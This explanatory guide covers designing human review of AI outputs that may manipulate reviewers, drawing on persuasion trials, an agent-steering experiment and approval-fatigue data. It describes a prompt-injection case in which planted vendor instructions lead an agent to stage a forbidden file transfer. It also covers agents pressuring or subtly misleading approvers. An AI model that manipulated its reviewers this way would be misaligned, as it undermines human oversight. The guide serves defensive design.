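# How to design human review of AI outputs that may manipulate the reviewer

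## How reading an AI output can compromise its reviewer

Human review of AI outputs is a safeguard in which a person reads an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it. Doctors review diagnostic suggestions, police officers review risk scores, and programmers review requests from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor, treats the time just before an output takes effect as the most consequential for review, because a person can still stop it. When the output is text, however, reading it can change the reviewer's judgment, on which the safeguard depends.

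*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how little information a reviewer may have. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note containing planted instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this auditor, the agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary. If the reviewer sees only the agent's own description of the request, nothing on the screen shows that the file contains the raw rows the user said not to send.

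A reviewer is someone who reads AI output in order to approve, reject, grade or investigate it. The review pipeline is the series of steps between the model producing an output and a decision taking effect. Exposure is how much AI output a reviewer takes in, in what form, over how long, and with how much chance to converse with the AI. The definition includes time and conversation because, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out, a system in conversation can adjust its approach to each reply, and a long exchange can shift a person in steps too small to notice. A reviewer is compromised when their verdict follows the AI's influence instead of the output's merits. The verdict may still be right, which is partly why the problem is hard to spot.

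### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and incentives

Plenty of influence is harmless. An agent that points the reviewer to the right log entry may rightly change the reviewer's mind. This is rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They treat deception, which instils a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. An output can also manipulate without any falsehood, for example by playing on a tired reviewer's wish to go home. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good health research and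 shames the client's body in the same session.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines both terms by their effect on the reader instead of the method used. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the available relevant information and adequate time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Suppose a reviewer thinks a file is 60% likely to be safe, but would settle on 70% in semi-ideal conditions. A message that raises her estimate to 95% is deceptive by this test because it leaves her further from 70% than she began, even though it moved her in the right direction.

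The test does not require secrecy or an intention to mislead, so nobody has to settle whether a language model has intentions. However, Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model by direct comparison would take thousands of hours of human work. The test also needs some adjustment for review, because Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity at large, for instance on the public internet, whereas the fact that matters about report.csv is in a private activity log.

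*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. A filter that looks only for manipulative phrasing may therefore remove the wrong texts. For designing review, manipulation is best understood by its effect, as influence that leads a person away from what they would conclude or choose on good reflection.

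A reviewer who is bribed or threatened may understand an AI output perfectly and approve it anyway, so better evidence will not help. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) usefully separates incentivisation (inducements such as bribes, and coercion such as blackmail) from persuasion and deception when it classifies the ways an AI system might sway a company's employees. Persuasion may be rational or non-rational, and deception may be explicit (a false claim) or implicit (leaving out contrary evidence). The paper counts even rational persuasion as manipulation, because it classifies moves in an attack and includes reasons that are only superficially valid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that in July 2026 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused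 to do.

In the invoice case the differences would look like this:

| Influence | What it works on | What the agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Beliefs, through reasons the reviewer can check | "These log entries show which rows I copied into the file." |
| Manipulation without falsehood | The choice, through bias or emotion | "The auditor is waiting, and everyone else has signed off." |
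| Deception | Beliefs, through a false claim or an omission | "The file contains totals only." |
| Incentive | What the reviewer stands to gain or lose | "Approve this and I will finish your overdue report tonight." |

### A true argument that misleads

Suppose the agent writes, "The file contains every figure the auditor needs to confirm the totals." This is true, since the auditor can confirm the totals from the raw rows, and it is a relevant reason to send the file. But it also draws the reviewer's attention away from the only fact that matters, and we may suppose the agent wrote it for that purpose.

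Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, the sentence could count as rational persuasion. It is manipulation only if choosing a true fact for its misleading effect counts as "misrepresenting information", and their wording doesn't settle that. Dassanayake and colleagues would call it implicit deception. Tarsney's test is based on what the reviewer would decide if she had the log and the user's instruction in front of her and enough time to read both. She would refuse, and the sentence pushes her towards approval, so it is both deceptive and manipulative. If the user had permitted raw rows, the same sentence would have been neither, because its status depends on the rest of the evidence and not on the motive for selecting it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of AI deception, uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for statements like this one, which are technically true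 but mislead through framing, emphasis or implication.

Models produce slanted text without any instruction to deceive, and often without leaving anything out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts. Every model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another under an institution's goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. On a measure where dropping one adverse fact would register as 0.33, the largest average shift was 0.03. The wording changed much more, in ways such as describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". On a scale where 0 means the presentation is neutral and 1 means every mention of a fact favours the goal, the shift ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Favourable facts also tended to appear earlier. JANUS scored texts and did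 not test readers, so it does not show how many verdicts such wording would change. But its results do mean that a reviewer could check every sentence, find each one true and complete, and still come away with a slanted impression.

### Four ways a reviewer comes to harm

An AI output can leave its reviewer with a false belief, a changed decision, a habit of deferring to the AI, or a psychological injury. A false belief is the most straightforward of these harms. For example, the reviewer might wrongly think that report.csv holds totals. Reviewers can't feel that a belief is false while they hold it, but a colleague can check it against a record, so this harm is comparatively easy to correct.

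An AI can change a person's decision without giving them any false beliefs, and people tend not to notice this either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote those titles, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page. Only 22.3% of the chatbot's users reported any steering, and that share fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the large majority of those who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still preferred it.

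Training reviewers to distrust AI is a weak defence on its own. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) read AI summaries alongside user reviews and ranked the summaries as the less influential source. The summaries were actually the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Noticing the influence may not be enough either. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) were influenced by arguments tailored to their personal circumstances even though they acknowledged that influence.

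Deferral means letting the AI settle a question that was the reviewer's to decide, knowingly or not. Repetition alone can cause it, even without manipulative text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing such prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own code, so people with more to lose might do better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that the habit of approving has more to do with small, repeated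 prompts than with the agent in general.

Approval prompts may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that they often show a command but not its effect, so a reviewer who approves the routine-looking `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Reviewers can feel the fatigue, and may even know that they are clicking through, but they will not notice the one command they should have rejected. The EDPS adds that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

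Of the four harms, reviewers are most likely to notice psychological injury, because it consists of distress. Its best-known form is secondary trauma, in which people develop trauma symptoms from viewing or hearing about harm done to others. This is a familiar risk for content moderators. The other three harms can leave a reviewer feeling normal, so a pipeline that relies on reviewers to report that they have been compromised will miss most of those cases.

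### The review pipeline

A full pipeline has six stages, though many real ones lack some of them:

model → filter or rewriter → reviewer → second reviewer → hold → action

The designer can vary what reviewers see, who sees it, and when the decision takes effect.

What reviewers see depends on how the AI's output is processed before it reaches them. Filtering withholds whole outputs, redaction removes parts of an output, and rewriting has another model or person restate it. All three can reduce bandwidth, the number of bits of information that can pass from the AI to the reviewer. At the extreme, a yes or no carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for rhetoric or evidence.

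Who sees the output matters because reviewers fail in different ways. Reviewers are independent only if their errors do not share a cause, so two people who read the same persuasive message are not independent, even if they never speak to each other. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who correct it afterwards. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives, and Laux argues that institutions should plan for overseers who fail.

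A hold is a fixed delay between a reviewer's approval and the approved action. It gives a later check a chance to prevent harm instead of only repairing it. It is less clear whether a delay helps the original reviewer, because few of the book buyers changed their minds even after learning about the sponsorship.

### The conflict between exposure and evidence

Having reviewers read less may reduce the risk that an AI output compromises them, but it can also lead them to approve more unsafe requests. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 agent requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the screen also showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a full log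 of events. The fourth screen organised these same facts and included a single statement of what the action would do, and volunteers who used it approved 24.2%.

The study was small and exploratory, and the effect of the last step is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the log and the organised screen was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Still, most of the improvement came from giving people more to read. Because the study varied evidence and not persuasion, it measured what reviewers lose when material is withheld, but not what they might gain.

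A reviewer who reads a good summary instead of the AI's output has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the summary. Hossain and colleagues build theirs from a recorder that logs the agent's actions and never relies on the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor behind the summary detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the rest would have reached a reviewer with no warning. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the organised summary screen, the same number as with the plain log.

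The same conflict arises with Tarsney's test. A reviewer gets closer to semi-ideal conditions by receiving all the relevant information, and any cut in what she sees may remove some of it. Removing the agent's commentary but keeping the log helps when the output is an action, because she can check the files and recipients involved without relying on the agent's account. It helps much less when the output is itself an argument, such as a research plan or an assessment of whether a system is safe to release, because the reasoning that could mislead the reviewer is what she has to review. A rewriter that removes the persuasion and keeps the evidence must first tell them apart, which is a large part of the reviewer's job.

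## Trials that measured how persuasive AI systems are

How strictly a pipeline should limit reviewers' exposure to AI text depends on how much the text can change their views, and on which of its features are most persuasive. The best measurements come from trials with members of the public, mostly on political questions. In a typical trial, a participant rates their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, converses with an AI system instructed to argue for the policy, and then rates their agreement again. The researchers compare these later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that participants' later ratings were, on average, 10 points closer to the position the AI argued for than the control group's ratings were.

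### Early comparisons with human persuaders

In the early trials, AI was not clearly more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, the AI persuaders did better by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so either side could have been slightly ahead. The results varied a good deal, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the comparisons used a single static message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025.

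The oldest results leaned towards the human persuaders, and the running average rose to a very slight AI lead as results from 2024 and 2025 came in. Better models could explain the change, but Hölbling and colleagues point out that the later studies also used live conversation more. When they analysed model, format and subject together, conversations did much better than static messages. The same analysis put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. With so many factors and only 12 results, the analysis may be fitting noise, a risk they acknowledge.

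### More facts, more persuasion, less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports a study large enough to vary these factors separately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

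Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, could affect persuasiveness more than model size did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points overall, but size made no reliable difference among models that AI companies had post-trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, from a base of 7.3, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A designer therefore can't assume that a small model is safe for reviewers to talk to.

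Personalisation added only 0.4 points. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained models on details such as age and political party, but no method added more than a point. On this evidence, hiding a reviewer's identity from the AI would be easy but would not achieve much, at least for a single conversation.

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Models given this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions.

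Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations with that combination averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A reviewer who checked one of the claims at random would still find it accurate 70% of the time.

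The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff led the study, suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If so, an output unusually dense with claims deserves suspicion even when nobody intended to deceive.

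### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Newer trials have found a clear AI lead, whereas the meta-analysis found rough parity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments, committing to their main analyses before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first three, a web platform randomly matched each participant with an AI or human persuader, without saying which, to discuss one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to argue from information because that strategy had worked best before.

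The researchers tried to give the AI strong human competition. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about and had three weeks' notice. They competed for a top prize of £1,000 and were also paid for each conversation according to how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

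| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
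| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments the analysis pools. The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. The share who switched may be more useful for review than the average shift, because a review usually ends in a yes or a no.

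People give up nothing by changing a survey answer, so in the fourth experiment the researchers measured gifts of money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first conversed with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, or, in the control group, with an AI about something non-political. Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions over fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions about donating. That is a fair objection about fundraising, but a reviewer also gives up almost nothing when they click to approve an agent's request, so the low stakes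 make this experiment more like review.

### The AI at human speed and length

The second experiment produced the most useful result for designing review. In the first, the debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To match the debaters' pace and length more closely, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and had a target average of 51 words. The models did not follow the length instruction reliably, so the researchers adjusted it every day, and the final average was 55 words.

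In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After the coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The gap between them and the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

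Slowing the AI and shortening its replies reduced the gap between it and the coached debaters to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The constraint seems to have worked mainly by reducing how much information the AI gave. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, while the number of turns hardly changed. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75).

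However, an AI that matches coached champion debaters is still very persuasive. These figures imply that the constrained AI moved opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with nearly 14 for the unconstrained one. Removing about four fifths of the words and two thirds of the claims reduced the effect by only about 30%. This fits the researchers' finding that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that going from 4 claims to 12 adds about as much as going from 12 to 37. On that curve, a pipeline that cut a third of the claims from a long AI output would reduce its effect by only about a point and a half, so modest trimming probably does little to protect reviewers.

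The researchers changed length and speed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. They also don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing, or readers may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If readers are impressed by the number, showing reviewers one claim at a time might help. If a single well-chosen argument accounts for most of the persuasion, a limit on length will fail against any model that can guess which argument to put first.

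Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. They had little chance to check, since 37 claims in a conversation of median length would come to one every 23 seconds.

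### Conversation and repeated contact

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a 200-word persuasive message that participants read without being able to reply. Messages written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversations with the same model moved it 3.6 points more, an increase of 52%. For GPT-4o the increase was 41%. The comparison does not separate dialogue from length, since the message takes about a minute to read and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Even so, removing the chat window leaves most of the effect in place, since about two thirds of it remained when participants could only read.

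These figures describe single conversations, but a reviewer may work with the same system every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a trial led by Hannah Kirk, studied repeated contact. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to act as a social partner, for instance by mirroring a user's emotions. About 3,500 people used different versions over a month. Those who used relationship-seeking versions became 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effect was strongest for moderately relationship-seeking versions.

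In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen reports that people in this trial sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit. Participants who were more distressed at being separated from the AI also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship, although this is only a correlation.

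The trial did not test whether users who are attached to an AI judge its work more leniently. They plausibly might, because a reviewer who would miss a familiar assistant has a reason to pass its work regardless of its merits. This would be closer to an incentive than to persuasion. If attachment does make reviewers more lenient, a screen for extreme warmth would miss the versions with the strongest effect.

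### Why the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

If AI can beat champion debaters, one would expect to see the consequences by now, but so far they are hard to find. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In the *Science* study, the researchers also question whether people would sustain long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Ben Tappin, a co-author of both studies, has argued that exposure matters more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion online, because exposure varies far more from message to message.

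Linch judges current AI to be somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what people believe others think. In reaching this judgment, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. A second essay, Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), adds that people in industries that depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do. If AI matched these professionals at many of their tasks, we would expect them to use it much more, as software engineers do. This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can talk anyone into anything, although firms may have other reasons to hold back.

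The argument about attention mostly fails for reviewers, though, because their employer pays them to read the output to the end. This removes the obstacle that Simon expects to protect everyone else. In this respect, reviewers resemble paid trial participants more than voters with phones. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, argues that personal interaction time is the main limit on persuasion, so AI could have a large influence without superhuman skill if people spent many hours with it. Some reviewing jobs require people to spend that much time with AI.

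Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in a similar format, the model scored around the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, and the Zurich accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The experiment was unethical, but it suggests that AI persuasion need not weaken outside the laboratory when people have come to read arguments.

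Reviewers may still pay too little attention, as seems to happen with Claude Code users, who approve nearly all permission prompts. A reviewer who skims will absorb less of an AI's argument, but their approval is also less reliable. Designers therefore can't rely on inattention as a defence, and more conscientious reviewers will absorb more of the persuasive text.

Reviewers have some advantages over the participants. They normally know that they are reading an AI's output, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2026 trials what they were talking to. Knowing this probably helps less than it should, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Many reviewers can also open a log, run the code or look up a source, which is likely to matter more. The participants had to judge the claims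 as they arrived in a chat window.

### What follows for exposure

The trials support limiting the number of claims more than searching for suspicious rhetoric. A filter that removed emotional appeals would pass the fact-heavy texts that persuaded people most. But participants in the constrained condition also learned less, and some of the information a reviewer would lose may be evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to let the AI make a few claims, each with a link to a record the reviewer can open, and supply more only on request. Nobody has yet tested this format against a persuasive model.

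Slowing the AI down is attractive because it removes no evidence, but we don't know whether it works without also shortening the messages. Even if it does, a reviewer would make better use of a 92-second pause by checking the activity log than by waiting for the next message, so a delay should probably come with something to check.

Removing dialogue is harder to judge because it should lower the AI's influence, but it also stops reviewers from asking questions that help them check the output. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent copied a file can often find out from the log or a colleague. If only the agent can explain, a written question with one short answer would keep most of the benefit of asking and give the agent fewer chances to adapt to the reviewer's doubts.

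It is uncertain how far these results apply to human review of AI outputs, partly because the trials measured shifts in opinion. Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so a shift of 10 points could be a mistake or an improvement. By Tarsney's test, a participant who moved after reading accurate and relevant facts may have come closer to the opinion they would hold in semi-ideal conditions. In review, shifts towards a wrong verdict do the harm, and none of these trials measured how often a person with the right answer and access to the evidence would abandon that answer. The models also had explicit instructions to persuade by informing. A model pursuing its own aim might choose other methods, and most models in ordinary use are not trying to win an argument at all. The effects faded substantially over the following months, but that matters little if the approved action takes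 effect the same day.

The other large unknown is whether professionals are any safer when reviewing work in their own field. In the 2026 trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Because both figures are relative to human persuaders, they don't show how far the AI moved informed participants. Knowing about a policy debate is also very different from having a radiologist's or an engineer's training, so the trials can't settle the question for professionals.

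## Professionals who were steered by AI advice without noticing

The best evidence on professionals working in their own field comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial that Anthropic released in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of programmes and treatments, analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time.

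These analysts were producing work with an agent, whereas a reviewer judges work that an AI has already produced. The jobs are still similar, because the analysts had to accept or reject the agent's suggestions and answer for the result. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the trial tested the assumption that the agent can write the code and offer advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

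### How the coin flips worked

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, about 40% of whom had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It considered the service worth keeping if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

This left the analyst to choose between crop yield per hectare and crop yield per unit of operating cost. Both measures are defensible, but they can give different answers. For example, advice that persuades farmers to buy less fertiliser might raise yield per unit of cost and leave yield per hectare unchanged. A coin flip decided which measure each analyst's agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to treat this measure as its own preference, to bring it up when the analysis reached the choice of measure, and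 to defend it with the strongest case the data allowed. The instruction also forbade lying, inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and let the agent change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

Some analysts therefore heard an honest case for hectares, and others heard an honest case for costs. Because assignment to the two groups was random, any difference in how often they chose hectares, beyond random variation, must come from the agent's preference.

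The researchers did the same for three other analytical decisions and for the final recommendation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports how often the analysts' choices matched the agent's:

| Decision | The two options | Matched the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
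| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or bigger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Changes over time, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

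The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. All the analysts had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves as proficient or expert. They knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

### What the analysts chose

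The 86% figure makes the agent's influence look slightly larger than it was, because an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with it half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference changed the choice in 72% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 83%. The remaining 28% of choices would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, and half of those matched the agent by luck. Adding that 14% to the 72% gives 86%. (This assumes that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent.)

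In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its recommendation. A coin flip decided whether the agent agreed or disagreed. Analysts switched sides in 60% of the cases where it disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. The numbers are small, but the difference is too big to put down to chance. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan before involving the agent. When the agent argued for a different option on two of the decisions, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

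KIberblick reports that the agent gave its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In most cases, then, the agent did not have to change a view the analyst had already stated. It also seldom explained why a competent specialist might choose the other option.

The agent had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the registered analysis, the difference was 17 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). Another registered test examined whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110).

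This is not very reassuring, because the earlier choices had left little to decide by the time an analyst had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four preferences on method, each set by a coin flip, were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A pipeline that requires human approval only at the end could therefore miss most of the AI's influence. This is a particular problem if reviewers, like the users of Claude Code, approve almost every small step.

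### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

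The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret because the questions asked for reasons, and someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give the argument and leave out where it came from. The rating of ownership is a more direct measure of awareness. Nearly half of the analysts did not claim the recommendation as mainly their own, so at least some of them noticed the agent's contribution. But nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences, and nothing in its honest arguments would have revealed this.

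The analysts' confidence matters more for review. They rated their confidence in their recommendation from 0 (little better than a coin toss) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. A manager who used these scores to choose which analyses to recheck would have learned almost nothing about who had deferred to the agent.

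### How far to trust the result

The trial had only 50 participants and used one task, with synthetic data and a fictional client. As KIberblick points out, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis for its result. Selective analysis alone is very unlikely to explain a 72-point effect, but the late registration gives more reason to be wary of the weaker results, such as the effect on the final recommendation.

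An agent told to argue for one side may also have more influence than an ordinary agent, which might mention both options. But ordinary agents also favor certain options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. A trial of 50 people could easily have missed a modest protective effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is more encouraging. It studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring assessment with the same agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into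 parts and scrutinised the agent's work, though they finished less of the task as a result. Thinking aloud may have made everyone more careful than usual.

These findings are compatible if expertise helps people catch mistakes but is less help in noticing that an AI has settled an open question. The coin-flip trial usually offered no mistake to catch, because either option would have passed a competent check. A reviewer who looks only for errors would find nothing wrong with an analysis in which the agent had made every choice.

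### Whether taking reasonable advice is a failure

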